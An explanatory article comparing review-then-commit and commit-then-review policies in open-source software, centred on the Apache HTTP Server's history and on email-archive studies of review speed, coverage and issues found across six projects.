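# Review-then-commit and commit-then-review: when software changes are reviewed, and what follows for code written by AI agents

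## The two policies and how they can be compared

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program and looks for mistakes. Projects with many contributors have to decide when this happens. Under review-then-commit (RTC), a change must be approved before it enters the shared code. Under commit-then-review (CTR), developers the project trusts add their changes directly, and colleagues review them afterwards and can remove bad ones. Both names come from the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit organisation behind the Apache web server and many other open-source projects. Its projects still use both policies, and it advises new committers to check which one their project follows.

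CTR developed among people who knew each other's work. Coding agents are AI systems that write, test and submit changes with little or no human help on each step. Whether a policy built on trust in known colleagues would work for them is an open question. Any answer has to start from the human projects, where the two labels cover a wider range of practices than they seem to.

### One bug fix, two routes

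*Version Control*, part of Producing OSS, a handbook on running open-source projects, gives an example in which a developer announces a fix for a server program that keeps crashing on Mac OS X. The developer asks a colleague called Jay to check that the fix does not misuse the allocator, the part of the program that hands out memory. Suppose the fix does misuse it, by releasing the same piece of memory twice in one rare case.

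Under either policy, the developer first edits a private copy of the project and runs the tests. The version control system, usually Git, can show the edit as a diff, which lists the changed lines with a little of the surrounding code. Committing stores the change in that system so that it can go into future releases. In Git, a programmer commits to a private copy first and publishes later, but the "commit" in RTC and CTR happens when the change reaches trunk, the main line of the shared code. Merging a pull request into trunk therefore counts as a commit in this sense.

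Under RTC, the developer mails the diff to the project's list, or puts the change on a branch (an isolated copy of the code) and opens a pull request, which is a request to review and merge the branch. Jay reads the diff, spots the double release and asks for a correction. The developer revises the fix and Jay approves it. A committer, someone who can change the shared code directly, then adds it to trunk. Nobody else ever gets the faulty version. But the original crash stays in trunk for as long as Jay takes to answer, and it remains there if Jay is on holiday and nobody steps in.

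Only committers can use CTR; under either policy, a newcomer's patch must go through someone else first. Our developer commits at once, and the crash disappears from trunk the same morning. The version control system emails the diff to the project's list. Jay reads it that evening and finds the double release, but several colleagues have already updated their copies and have the flaw too. The developer can commit a correction or revert the fix with a new commit that undoes it. If they disagree and Jay is a committer, Jay can veto the change on technical grounds, and it must then be removed. If Jay is on holiday and doesn't read the diff, the faulty fix stays in trunk.

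So silence has opposite effects. Under RTC an unanswered change stays out of trunk, and under CTR it stays in.

### What counts as RTC

The Apache Software Foundation's *ASF Glossary* defines review-then-commit (RTC) as a policy that requires "consensus approval" before any change enters the code. At Apache, this means at least three binding votes in favour and no veto. The glossary defines commit-then-review (CTR) as a policy that lets developers "make changes at will", subject to a later veto. The Foundation classes CTR as an application of lazy consensus, the rule that silence counts as assent. It recommends CTR for rapid prototyping but warns that, without mandatory review, the policy "may let more bugs through in daily practice". The glossary gives no measurements to support this warning. InfoQ's *A case study of Apache peer/code review processes* quoted nearly the same words in 2007.

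Projects that call their policy RTC often require fewer than the three approvals in the Apache Software Foundation's definition. Christopher, a developer on Apache Fluo, pointed out to his colleagues that their contributor guide linked to that definition, although in practice they had one committer other than the author review a change. Apache Traffic Server's guidelines, on the Foundation's wiki, openly replace consensus approval with at least one favourable vote. Apache Ambari's *How to Commit* requires an independent committer familiar with the affected area to review each normal change, and says that passing tests do not replace that review.

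Review policies vary more outside Apache. *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* (Rigby, German and colleagues, 2014) sorts the policies of 25 successful open-source projects into CTR and five forms of RTC.

| Form of RTC | What happens before commit | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Informal | No written policy; people send patches to the mailing list and discuss them there | PHP, phpMyAdmin |
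| Strong | Every developer needs a review, however senior; these two projects ask for two reviewers | MySQL, Mozilla |
| Maintainer | The person who owns that part of the code must approve | GCC, Linux, FreeBSD |
| Lazy | A core developer posts the change with a deadline; if nobody responds, that counts as approval | Apache, Subversion |
| Tracker-based | Reviewers work in a web tool such as Bugzilla instead of on the mailing list | Eclipse, Mozilla, KDE, GNOME |

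A project can use more than one of these forms. Mozilla appears in two rows because tracker-based review is defined by where people review, while the other forms are defined mostly by whose approval a change needs. Informal RTC was the most common form. Nine of the projects also allowed CTR, always alongside some kind of RTC, so "a CTR project" nearly always means a project that uses CTR for some changes or some people. Only strong RTC excludes CTR altogether.

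Lazy RTC is hard to classify. The developer waits before committing, but may commit even if nobody responds, and Rigby and colleagues describe the project as assuming that others have read the change. This is not RTC by Apache's own rules, because the Apache Software Foundation's voting rules forbid lazy consensus for code changes wherever RTC is in force. Lazy RTC treats silence more as CTR does, but adds a delay before the commit.

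The survey is a limited guide to current practice. It dates from Rigby's 2011 doctoral dissertation, *Understanding open source software peer review*, when much review happened by email. The researchers chose projects for their success and read policy pages, which can differ from what people do. For example, one project on the Apache Software Foundation's wiki lists CTR as its formal policy and adds that peers review the code in practice.

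### Commit, release and deployment

People who object to CTR often picture an unread change going straight to users. Whether it does depends on two later events.

The Apache Software Foundation's *Release Policy* defines a release as "anything that is published beyond the group that owns it". Apache projects must direct outsiders to official releases and away from the raw source code and nightly builds. *How Apache Projects Use Consensus* calls declaring a release a "hard-to-reverse" decision, and the Foundation asks the project's management committee to vote on each one. Before voting in favour, committee members must download, compile and test the package on their own machines.

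Deployment happens when somebody installs a version and starts using it. The administrator of a web server may deploy a new Apache release the next day or a year later. A company that runs its own website may have no releases in Apache's sense and instead deploy trunk to its own machines, sometimes within hours of a commit.

If the next release is three weeks away, Jay can review the crash fix that evening or the following week, and no user outside the project will encounter the bug that frees memory twice. But if the project deploys trunk every hour, the same policy exposes users to the bug before Jay has reviewed the fix.

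Some projects change policy as a release approaches. SpamAssassin, a spam filter, typically keeps trunk under CTR until a release is near, then either switches trunk to RTC or creates a release branch under RTC, according to the Apache Software Foundation's *The Different Development Modes*. In 2004 the project's *3.0.0 schedule* set the changeover for 09:00 UTC on 31 May, the start of the feature freeze, three days before the first pre-release. Such a switch applies only to later changes, so it does not require anyone to review commits that went unread in the preceding months. The release vote does not require this either, since people can compile and test a package without reading the commits in it.

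The same distinction helps in judging teams' reasons for RTC. Stackable's *ADR003* (2020) records the software company's choice of RTC, which it made partly so that it would release only reviewed code. A team could also achieve this by committing first and holding the release until someone had reviewed every change in it, but it would need a reliable list of unreviewed changes, which RTC makes unnecessary. The company's other stated aim was a clean commit history, which RTC serves more directly because corrections happen before the change reaches trunk.

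### Reviewed later, or never

That list of unread changes is the weak point of CTR, because nothing about committing a change forces anyone to review it later.

Subversion, a version control system whose developers borrowed many policies from Apache, did not at first ensure that commits were reviewed. One of its founders recalls in Producing OSS's *Setting the Tone* that bugs slipped in that a reviewer should have caught. Then the developer Greg Stein began to review every line of every commit and post his comments on the public list. Others took up the habit, and eventually a committer who got no reaction would worry and ask whether anyone had looked yet. The project did not have to change its rule allowing developers to commit before review. Stein, who had time to spare, made the difference, and by the time he left for a new job, the others were reviewing commits without him.

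A student software course had more trouble with a similar arrangement. In Third Bit's *Entry-Level Code Review Procedures?* (2008), the instructor reports that the system mailed each commit's diff to a list where volunteers replied with comments. He thought it worked fairly well for almost no set-up effort. Some students said afterwards that commits "got lost in the cracks", and others had trouble following threads that drifted from review into design. The Apache Software Foundation also relies on an email after every commit, which it describes as a backstop against code going in without oversight, but the email doesn't ensure that anyone reviews the change.

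Outsiders cannot easily tell how often people take that chance. Rigby and colleagues sensibly count a patch as reviewed only if someone replied to it, but they acknowledge that a reviewer who reads a change and finds nothing wrong may leave no trace. An unanswered commit may therefore have been read carefully by several people or by nobody. This makes review coverage, the share of changes that someone other than the author has reviewed, hard to measure under CTR.

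RTC leaves a record of approval, but a change can still get through with very little reading. At Apache, a vote for a patch under RTC strongly implies that the voter has tested it. SpamAssassin's guidelines ask people not to vote for a patch unless they did something to check it. But they also tell reviewers who don't understand the code to do their best and, failing that, to vote on its structure and quality, because RTC needs enough people voting. The guidelines also exempt trivial patches from the vote.

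### Three measures

A fair comparison needs quantities that mean the same thing under both policies. The first is defect escape, which happens when a defect passes review and tests and reaches users. The defect Jay found on the evening after the commit did not escape if there was no release or deployment in between, although colleagues may have lost an afternoon to it. The number of problems reviewers find does not measure escapes, since a long list of objections may reflect sharp reviewers or sloppy code. How long defects remain matters as well as how many get in, so the second quantity is the exposure window, the time a defective change stays in trunk, or in use, before somebody removes it. The time in trunk and the time in use can be very different for the same bug.

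The second measure is reviewers' attention, meaning who reads changes, how soon, and how much of the committed work they review. Under RTC, a shortage of reviewers is visible at once because work piles up. Christopher worried about this in Fluo, where few reviewers were active and a lull could stall everything. One option he gave his colleagues was to switch formally to CTR, which would have ended the waiting but not added any reviewers.

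The third is how hard a change is to undo. Apache OpenOffice's *Decision Making* explains that the office suite's developers work under CTR in most cases because version control gives them a "time machine". They switch to RTC at the end of a release cycle, and for actions that version control cannot undo, such as bulk edits to the bug database. Apache Solr's *Commit Policy*, from a search-software project, sets different rules for different types of change. Committers may make simple bug fixes at will. New functions should be put up for review first, because they add interfaces for other people's programs to call, and withdrawing an interface is "non-trivial". If no feedback comes within a reasonable time, the committer may go ahead and fall back on CTR.

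A revert repairs only trunk. Once a faulty version is running somewhere, its operators also need to return the system to the earlier version (a rollback). A rollback will not restore data the fault has already damaged.

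## The Apache HTTP Server, from patch votes to commit-then-review

The Apache HTTP Server is the web server around which the Apache Software Foundation formed in 1999. Its developers began with a strict form of RTC and adopted CTR in 1998. They now use both policies on separate branches of the same code.

### Voting on every patch

In early 1995 the most popular web server was a free program from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois. Work on it had stalled after its author, Rob McCool, left, and webmasters were writing their own fixes. According to the Apache HTTP Server Project, eight of them formed the Apache Group that February to combine these fixes. They lived in different countries, had other jobs and had no manager to settle arguments, so they voted by email.

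Roy Fielding, one of the eight, later outlined how the process changed, with dates, in *Process Evolution* (Fielding, 1997). According to the outline, members at first mailed each other patches, which are files of changed lines that another programmer can apply automatically. They counted the votes on each patch, applied the winning patches and generated a new release.

In September 1995 Fielding and Rob Hartill wrote the procedure down in the Apache Group's *Apache voting rules and guidelines*. Someone uploaded a patch to a shared directory, and anyone could call a voting session if volunteers came forward to count the votes and build the next version. Voting normally had to stay open for at least three days. A member could vote +1 only after reading the patch's description, applying it to the current source and seeing no bad side effects. A patch needed three such votes and no veto to pass.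 After the builder assembled the new version, members had at least 24 hours to try it before the public release, so a fix normally took at least four days to reach users once voting began.

These conditions required voters to test the patched server but not, strictly, to study the changed code. That made some sense for a program that ran on many kinds of machines, since three voters might well test a patch on three different systems.

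The rules already had exceptions. Members voted on documentation changes only while they were being made or afterward, though authors had to give 24 hours' notice before replacing an existing document. In a security emergency, the group could link to a patch from its home page as soon as the author had tested it. In a "lazy" mode, meant for times such as the start of a development cycle, 48 hours without a veto counted as approval. The surviving text includes changes that another member, Ken Coar, made in August 1997, so the lazy mode may not date from 1995.

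Any three members could approve a patch, so the system suited volunteers who worked on the server two or three days a week. It worked much less well when development was fast and concentrated, and the votes regularly caused friction.

### From a shared repository to CTR

In January 1996 the group gave its members remote access to a shared repository in CVS, an early version control system. Committers could now put changes straight into the common source, and the system emailed a diff of every change to a list. Reviewers no longer had to fetch and apply a patch before trying it, as they had under patch voting, because the change was already in the copy that every developer downloaded. Outsiders could download the current source too, which gave the group more testers.

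The emails made review after commit practical, but the group did not settle on it at once. Fielding's outline lists "Voting restored" for January 1997, a year after the repository opened, so voting must have lapsed before then. In *The Apache HTTP Server Project*, a talk on lessons from the project, Fielding (1998) labelled 1996–97 a period of "dislocation" and dated commit-then-review to 1998.

A slide from that talk, *Commit-then-Review 1998*, lists three problems: "fragmentation of primary developer time", a gap between reviews and working time, and an "imbalance of contributions". The slide doesn't elaborate, but patch voting would probably have caused all three. Suppose a developer has a free weekend and writes four fixes, each building on the one before. She has to wait until three members have time to apply and test the first. By then she is back at her paid job and has to resume the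 work in the evenings. If she also writes much of the code, her pace depends on colleagues who contribute far less. Under CTR she can commit all four fixes that weekend, and the others can read the diffs when they have time.

Fielding's remedy was to "commit changes first and review based on logs", with lazy consensus "when consensus is likely". That condition left contentious changes to be debated in advance. He also listed two automatic emails to keep everyone informed: the project's status file every other day and a weekly summary of open problem reports.

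All three of his reasons concern developers' time. He did not compare defects before and after the switch, so his account explains why CTR suited the group but not how it affected the server's quality.

### Votes, vetoes and silence

The project kept its voting rules after the change of policy, and the Foundation now applies a version of them to all its projects. A simple majority normally decides procedural questions. Code changes that go to a vote need consensus approval, which means three +1 votes and no veto, as in 1995.

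The Apache Software Foundation requires anyone who casts a veto to give a technical justification, such as a security hole or a loss of performance, and a veto without one doesn't count. A valid veto stands until the person who cast it withdraws it, however many colleagues disagree. If the justification is in doubt, the project's management committee decides whether it is valid, according to the foundation's glossary, but the committee cannot overrule a valid veto. Members with milder objections can cast fractional votes. Someone who votes -0.9, for example, dislikes the idea but won't block it.

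Under CTR, the veto lets one reader get a bad change removed from trunk without first winning others' support. In 1995, a veto that arrived after the deadline counted only if it came from someone who had earlier voted in favour. CTR has no such deadline, so the author can't be sure when a change is safe from a veto. The server project's guidelines still list a time limit on vetoes as an unresolved question, with two weeks suggested.

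The Foundation's ban on lazy consensus for code under RTC makes sense because a +1 there implies "I have tested this patch myself, and found it good," while silence may only mean that everyone was busy. If three days of silence could replace three votes, a patch could enter the code when nobody but its author had run it. Silence is no better as evidence under CTR, but there the project can still remove the change.

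### Ideas first, patches afterwards

The Apache HTTP Server Project summarizes its current policy as "Ideas must be review-then-commit; patches can be commit-then-review." A committer can fix a simple bug in trunk without notice, and the project trusts them to be highly confident in the fix. Doubtful changes, new features and large overhauls need discussion first. Committers must also get consensus approval before they change the meaning of a configuration setting, make the running program significantly larger, or alter what an existing function does for other people's modules.

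For a major change, the developer must give the mailing list 48 hours' notice, because the members are scattered around the world. Members can vote on the concept before anyone has written the code, so that disagreements come out "before too much work is done". A member may veto the concept and then withdraw the veto if the finished patch answers the objection. Treating major changes differently seems sensible, because colleagues can correct a small fix just as well after it lands, but will find it much harder to object to a whole design once the author has spent a month on it.

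The developers need not revert a vetoed change if a further fix immediately resolves the objection. They may not include the change in any public release while the veto stands, so the veto protects users even if nobody reverts the change for a week.

The guidelines are less clear about who can veto a change. One passage gives every committer a binding vote in technical discussions, while another appears to reserve binding votes for active members of the management committee and the main author of the code. Many committers are not on that committee, so on the narrower reading they can change trunk without prior approval but cannot veto a colleague's change.

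All this applies to trunk. The project also keeps release branches, which are separate lines of code for particular series of releases, such as version 2.4. Developers normally commit a fix to trunk first and then copy it to the branch, which they call a backport. The project requires consensus before a commit to an older branch like 2.4, so the same fix can go through CTR in trunk and RTC in the branch.

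### One fix, from trunk to release

In the spring of 2024, a fix for the server's encryption module, mod_ssl, was partway through this process. The module had stopped setting default parameters for Diffie-Hellman, a method two computers use to agree on a secret key over an open connection. The server could no longer use ciphers that depend on that method unless administrators had supplied their own parameters.

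A committer put the fix into trunk as revision 1916863. As a single bug fix, it needed no advance notice, but its author had to compile it successfully before it was committed. Under CTR, any review came after the commit.

Next, someone proposed the fix for version 2.4. The Apache HTTP Server Project's *APACHE 2.4 STATUS* is a text file in which committers list proposed backports and add their votes and comments below each one. The entry for this fix described the problem, gave the trunk revision and noted that the trunk patch worked on the branch unchanged. Two committers, rpluem and jorton, had voted +1. The fix needed one more vote before anyone could merge it into the branch.

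After changes are merged, the project checks the whole package before releasing it. A release manager tags a version, which fixes its contents, and builds an archive for people to test. At least three members of the management committee must vote for the release, and the votes in favour must outnumber those against. Voting normally lasts at least 72 hours, and the release manager's support counts only if he or she casts a vote.

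| Stage | Policy | Effect of one -1 vote | Effect of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trunk | CTR | A justified veto forces a revert or an immediate correction | The fix stays in |
| 2.4 branch | RTC | A justified veto keeps the fix out | The fix stays out |
| Release | Majority vote | It counts as one vote against | No release without three +1 votes |

Nobody can veto a release. If one person could, an objection to a single feature would hold up every other fix in the package, including security fixes. Developers usually cancel the vote if someone finds a serious problem, but in most cases the release manager makes the final decision.

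The project does stop some versions at this stage. The status file marks 18 of the 60 versions from 2.4.0 to 2.4.59 as tagged but not released. In July 2020 the project tagged 2.4.44 and 2.4.45 on consecutive days and released neither; 2.4.46 followed in August. The file doesn't give reasons, so some of the 18 may have had packaging mistakes rather than faults in the code. The release vote doesn't reliably stop defects, since the path traversal flaw of 2021 got into a release.

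### What the backport vote catches and what it costs

The mod_ssl fix was one of eight proposals then waiting for votes. It had two votes in favour, and the other seven had one each. Proposers commonly vote for their own patches, so a single +1 may mean that no one else has approved the backport, and three +1s may mean that only two other people have.

The backport vote can bring out objections to code already in trunk. One of the eight proposals would have added an option for specifying a source address. The change had gone into trunk as revision 1914045, but jorton voted -1 on backporting it to 2.4 because it appeared to duplicate an existing option. The vote gave the project another chance to notice the apparent duplication before users came to rely on the new option.

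Other patches wait on the stalled list. One, which changes the error code that the server returns when a proxied connection fails, was still there in 2024, with a link to a dispute from May 2013. One committer, elukey, asked for reviews of a small patch because he did not want it "sitting here for months/years without any action item". The stalled list also included a logging module, mod_journald, which had two votes, and support for systemd socket activation, which had one. Socket activation lets Linux start a service when a connection arrives. Both mod_journald and socket activation were still missing from version 2.4 in June 2026, according to the Apache HTTP Server Project's *Apache httpd — trunk (2.5.x/2.6) vs 2.4.x* (2026).

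In that comparison, the two lines split in November 2011. Since then developers have made about 12,560 commits to trunk alone and about 11,446 to the 2.4 branch alone, although most of the work on the branch is backporting from trunk. Trunk has still not become version 2.6. This limits what the Apache server can show about the safety of CTR, because for well over a decade most of the code its developers committed before review has had to pass a second review before reaching users of the stable version.

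CTR does apply to some changes to stable releases. In 2024 the exceptions on the branch were documentation, test scripts, code for single platforms other than Unix, and a few whole modules, including the one that manages security certificates. In an earlier status file, the committer wrowe described platform-specific quirks as something "which we process in CTR flow", but still added a +1 to record that the patch looked sane.

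Even where the vote applies, reviewers don't always test, so three +1 votes do not establish that three people ran the code. The Foundation takes a +1 to mean "I have tested this patch myself", but the Apache HTTP Server Project accepted a small fix for Windows with three votes, one of them marked "by inspection". Another voter noted that the patch was untested but looked straightforward enough to vote for. Reading may well be enough for a patch that only closes a resource during cleanup, and few volunteers keep a Windows machine ready for testing.

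### The rules in 2026

The Apache HTTP Server guidelines contained the same review rules in July 2026 as in December 2025, but the project had much more work to handle under them. In a draft report to the Foundation's board that May, the Apache HTTP Server Project (2026) described an extraordinary surge in vulnerability reports since February, which it attributed to people analysing the code with large language models. Most of the reports were valid. The project had 126 committers and 55 management committee members, but only a few were actively answering and sorting reports and reviewing patches, and the backlog was growing faster than they could handle. Version 2.4.67, released on 4 May, fixed eleven vulnerabilities, probably a record for one release.

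The guidelines make an exception for security fixes, which the project does not commit to trunk until it can publish everything about the vulnerability. Otherwise, a skilled attacker could work out the flaw from the diff while ordinary users had no warning. In practice, the developers kept these fixes private until they were preparing a release, which made more work for them and delayed the automated tests that run on the public code.

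In May 2026 the committer Joe Orton proposed letting committers push fixes for confirmed low-severity flaws, and perhaps moderate ones, to the public code like any other change, with messages worded to hide their security purpose. The Foundation's security team accepted the idea but warned against leaving such commits public for long before a release. Jean-Frederic (2026) voted to include moderate flaws. He added that Tomcat, another Apache server project, does not alter its commit messages and later identifies the commit that fixed each flaw.

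The proposal would bring more fixes into commit-then-review, so more people could read and test them sooner. But colleagues reviewing a committed change rely on its message as well as the diff, and any who did not know about the flaw would have to judge the fix without knowing its purpose. Whatever the committers decided, the guidelines in July still required the first commit of a security fix to include the best available description.

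## What the email archives of Apache and five other projects show

Fielding explained why CTR suited the Apache group's working hours, but he gave no figures on how reviewers behaved once people could commit first. The group's email provides some figures. Apache developers rarely met, so most of their comments on each other's code are still on public mailing lists, each with a date and a sender. Rigby, German and Storey (2008) used those lists in *Open source software peer review practices* to compare the server project's RTC and CTR reviews. In 2014, Rigby and colleagues extended the work to five more projects: Subversion, the FreeBSD operating system, the Linux kernel, and KDE and GNOME, two large collections of desktop software.

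In the email archives of Apache and five other projects, replies to commits usually came within hours and mostly from experienced developers. But more than nine commits in ten drew no reply, and the emails don't show whether anyone read those commits.

Rigby's team borrowed its measures from studies of formal inspection, a method Michael Fagan described in 1976. In an inspection, colleagues study a finished piece of work and then meet to list its defects, and someone records how many they found. Open-source developers keep no such records, so the team had to reconstruct each measure from their emails.

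### Finding reviews in old email

To find RTC reviews, the team used scripts to search for email threads that contained at least one diff. The 2008 study had searched for "PATCH" in the subject line, which Apache's developers usually included but other projects' developers often did not. When the team searched Apache's archive again with the new method, it found 1,236 more contributions, an increase of 60%.

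CTR reviews were easier to find. The subject line of every automatic commit notice begins with "cvs commit:" or "svn commit:", and replies keep that subject, so the scripts could collect the replies.

Many of the old emails lacked the headers that link a reply to the original message, so the scripts rejoined broken threads by date and subject. Developers also wrote from several addresses, so the team used a program to group similar names and addresses and then checked the groups by hand.

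Rigby and colleagues left out patches and commits that got no reply, which they compare to an inspection meeting that only the author attends. Their figures on speed, participation and problems found therefore describe only the changes that somebody answered. In Apache, about 2,600 of 32,000 commits got a reply.

| Project | Period | Patches posted | Patches with a reply | Commits | Commits with a reply |
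|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache | 1996–2005 | 4,600 | 74% | 32,000 | 8% |
| Subversion | 2003–2008 | 2,900 | 97% | 28,000 | 8% |
| FreeBSD | 1995–2006 | 73,000 | 34% | 385,000 | 6% |
| KDE | 2002–2008 | 22,000 | 36% | 565,000 | 3% |
| GNOME | 2002–2007 | 12,000 | 67% | 450,000 | no figure |
| Linux | 2005–2008 | 50,000 | 56% | 118,000 | no CTR |

The low figure for KDE is hard to interpret because some of its subprojects did not use CTR and others reviewed changes in web tools. Apache's 8% has smaller complications. Its archive starts two years before the group adopted CTR, and the researchers counted a reply to any commit notice as a CTR review, whatever the policy was at the time. The 32,000 commits also include patches that people had already discussed on the list. Even if each of the 3,400 patches that got replies became one commit, and none of those commits got a reply, excluding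 them would raise the reply rate only to about 9%.

### What an unanswered commit means

Rigby and colleagues see the lack of replies to 92% of Apache's commits as a good sign, since developers presumably read those commits and had nothing to add. Open-source developers have a norm of commenting only when they have something new to say, so a reply suggests that someone has noticed a possible problem. On this view, 8% of Apache's commits had a possible problem, and it would be surprising to find many more in a mature project.

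Yet when nobody answers a patch posted for review, the same article calls the patch "ignored". There is some reason to treat unanswered commits differently from unanswered patches. The projects' policies expect core developers to review every commit, and a bad commit can cause trouble for everyone who works on the code, while a bad patch on a mailing list harms nobody. But developers could have had these reasons to read every commit and still not have done so.

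Apache's reply rate of 8% is the share of commits that somebody reads multiplied by the share of those that prompt a reply. If developers read every commit, they found something to discuss in about 2,600 and nothing in the rest. Now suppose they read only a fifth of the commits and replied to 40% of those. They would have replied to about 2,560 commits, leaving nearly the same emails in the archive, but 25,600 commits would have gone unread. If the unread commits had problems just as often, about 10,000 of them would have gone into trunk with something a reviewer would have raised. The second case is hypothetical, and 40% may be far too high.

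Comparing Apache with Subversion gives a slight reason to think that Apache's developers weren't skipping most commits. Subversion's developers had picked up Greg Stein's habit of reviewing commits, and they answered 97% of posted patches, compared with 74% at Apache. If Apache's developers had been skipping most commits, one might expect Subversion's to have replied to a noticeably larger share, but the rate was 8% in both projects. However, Subversion's commits may have had fewer problems, or its developers may have been less inclined to comment, and this comparison covers only two projects.

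### How reviewers choose what to read

When the Apache study first circulated in 2007, InfoQ noted that some people questioned how the researchers had collected the data and why they had not spoken to Apache's developers. Rigby and Storey later read hundreds of reviews by hand and interviewed long-serving core developers for *Understanding broadcast based peer review on open source software projects* (2011). Rigby's dissertation gives the totals as 500 reviews and ten interviews across the six projects.

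Rigby and Storey studied what they call broadcast review, in which a patch or commit notice goes to everyone on the mailing list, possibly hundreds of people, and nobody is assigned to review it. Everyone might leave the work to someone else, or so many poorly informed people might join in that the discussion never reaches a decision. Rigby and Storey conclude that broadcast review nonetheless works well in practice.

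The developers said they reviewed code that interested them and fell within the part of the system they knew. They ignored patches that did not interest them rather than rush the review and miss a serious flaw. An author could post an ignored patch again later. FreeBSD's developers added that they answered only contributors who seemed knowledgeable, and that they struggled greatly to find someone with the right expertise for each patch. About two-thirds of the patches posted to FreeBSD went unanswered.

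Under RTC, this way of choosing causes the project to lose some good patches and discourages newcomers. It is riskier under CTR. If a committer changes an obscure part of the system that only one other person understands, and that person is busy, the others may well leave the change unreviewed for the same well-intentioned reason.

The interviews also help explain why Apache's reviews did not resemble inspections. Inspectors had to raise defects and leave the solutions for later, while open-source reviewers were more interested in the solution. A reviewer sometimes rewrote the code, and its original author then reviewed the new version. Since finding and fixing happened together, nobody counted the defects.

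### Busy months

One Apache developer feared that commit-then-review would become "commit-then-whatever". If reviewers' time is limited, their replies should level off when commits surge. To check this, Rigby and colleagues compared the number of commits each month with the number that drew a reply. The correlation was r = .80 for Apache, .82 for FreeBSD and .73 for Subversion, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relation and 0 is no linear relation. For KDE it was only .16, perhaps because of its mixture of policies.

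The number of reviews of posted patches was less closely correlated with the number of commits. Only FreeBSD (.64) and Linux (.55) had correlations above .50. Reviewers seem to have felt free to leave patches waiting.

The researchers conclude that CTR reviewers probably kept up with the work. Their correlations are evidence against a hard limit on attention, at least at the pace these projects worked, but weaker evidence about how much of the work reviewers covered. A project might have 100 commits in a quiet month and 300 in a busy one. If replies rise from 8 to 24, the reply rate stays at 8%. If they rise from 8 to 12, the rate falls to 4%, but replies still rise with commits. Either pattern, repeated over several years, can produce a high correlation.

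The correlation for Subversion leaves out a month with 1,400 commits and just 26 reviews, a reply rate below 2%. The project averaged a little over 400 commits a month, and the article does not explain the burst. Perhaps somebody made hundreds of mechanical edits that nobody needed to discuss. Removing an outlier like this is common practice in statistics, but reviewers would be most likely to fall behind in such a month.

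### Who replied, and how soon

Although the notices went to a whole mailing list, the median CTR review had one reviewer. The median for RTC was two in every project except GNOME. Research on inspections suggests that two reviewers find about as many defects as a larger group, so one reviewer is fewer than is usually advised. Some reviews may have had a second reader who kept quiet because a colleague had already raised the problem, but the archive doesn't record such readers.

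In a typical month at Apache, 16 people reviewed commits and produced 18 reviews between them. Rigby and colleagues report that the top reviewers took part in 72% of the project's CTR reviews. They define a top reviewer as someone at the 95th percentile, who at Apache took part in 13 reviews a month. Thirteen is 72% of 18, and 5% of 16 people is roughly one person. So it appears that a single developer, though not necessarily the same one each month, took part in nearly three-quarters of the recorded reviews in a typical month. Most of the 16 reviewers took part in only a few reviews, so the group was less robust than its size suggests.

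Reviewers who replied to a commit usually did so within hours. Across the four projects with CTR figures, the median first reply came between 1.9 and 4.0 hours after the commit, and three-quarters of first replies came within 9.4 to 12.8 hours, depending on the project. Only 2 to 3% of issues came up after more than a week. Rob Hartill, who had helped write Apache's voting rules, told the list in January 1998 that he had seen "hard to spot typos being pointed out within hours of a commit".

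The first replies to posted patches were almost as quick, with medians of 2.3 to 6.5 hours. But a typical RTC review lasted 23 to 46 hours from the first message to the last, compared with 5.6 to 19.4 hours for a typical CTR review.

Small changes must have helped keep reviews fast. With either policy, the median change under review was 11 to 35 lines long, and projects of both kinds insist on small, self-contained patches. A developer who already knows the code can read 20 lines between other tasks, whereas formal inspection of a finished product took weeks.

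The time to first reply is shorter than the exposure window for a faulty commit because it excludes the time that the repair took. The figures also leave out every defect that reviewers missed. If a user runs into a bug eight months after the commit that caused it and files a report, but nobody has replied to the old commit notice, the bug does not count among the 2 to 3% that surfaced late. After a week of silence, a committer can fairly infer that comments are now unlikely, but not that the change is sound.

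### Two statistical models

CTR reviews might be faster and shorter only because they cover smaller changes or involve fewer reviewers. To separate these influences, Rigby and colleagues fitted two regression models, which estimate how an outcome varies with one factor when the other measured factors stay the same.

The researchers' first model predicts the review interval, the time between the original message and the last reply. It uses the number of lines changed, the number of reviewers, how long the author and the most experienced reviewer had been on the mailing list, the author's recent work, and the combination of project and policy. The researchers measured recent work by adding up a developer's commits and review messages, counting those from the current month in full, those from the previous month as a half, and those from the month before that as a third.

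The model uses the logarithm of the interval, so its estimates translate into ratios. The estimate for CTR relative to RTC at Apache is −0.46. Since *e* to the power −0.46 is about 0.63, a CTR review took about 37% less time than an otherwise similar RTC review.

The second model predicts the number of issues discussed, which the researchers used as a substitute for the number of defects. Reviewers on these lists quote the diff and type their comments directly under the relevant lines. The scripts counted one issue each time new text interrupted the quoted diff. In one Subversion review, they counted two issues: a colleague objected that the code might use a meaningless value after an error, and that a certain check could never succeed. The author's replies, which acknowledged both mistakes, added none. By this count, CTR reviews at Apache contained about 26% fewer issues than comparable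 RTC reviews.

The published results compare every project with RTC at Apache. Comparing each project's CTR reviews with its own RTC reviews gives the following differences:

| Project | CTR review interval | Issues discussed under CTR |
|---|---|---|
| Apache | 37% shorter | 26% fewer |
| FreeBSD | 53% shorter | 37% fewer |
| Subversion | 49% shorter | 35% fewer |
| KDE | 78% shorter | 23% fewer |

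The difference in time has the same direction in every project, so it is unlikely to be a fluke at Apache. But part of it may come from how email threads work. Under RTC, an author who revises a patch often posts the new version in the same thread. Under CTR, the correction is a new commit, which normally gets its own notice and thread. The recorded CTR interval can therefore end before the repair, while the RTC interval includes it.

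The number of reviewers had the strongest association with both review time and the number of issues found. One more reviewer was associated with 28 more hours and 46% more issues, while doubling a change from 17 to 34 lines was associated with 1.8 more hours and 12% more issues. Changes with many problems attract more reviewers, so a project should not expect to find 46% more issues by adding one. The model of review time accounts for 29% of the variation, about the same as earlier models of inspection, and the model of issues accounts for roughly half.

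### Why fewer issues may mean better code or worse review

The second model already controls for the number of reviewers and the size of the change, so neither can easily explain the 26%. The changes committed before review may have had fewer problems, or reviewers may have let more problems pass once the code was committed.

The changes reviewed under CTR were probably better. Their median author had been on the project's list for between 558 and 1,269 days, depending on the project. For RTC the range was 275 to 564 days, and many of those authors contributed only once. The model adjusts for time on the list and for recent work, but not for how well authors knew the particular file or how carefully they had tested the change. The RTC reviews at Apache probably also dealt with harder changes, since its committers were supposed to discuss new features and doubtful changes in advance. Reviewers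 should ask more questions about a 20-line change to how the server handles passwords than about a 20-line correction to an error message.

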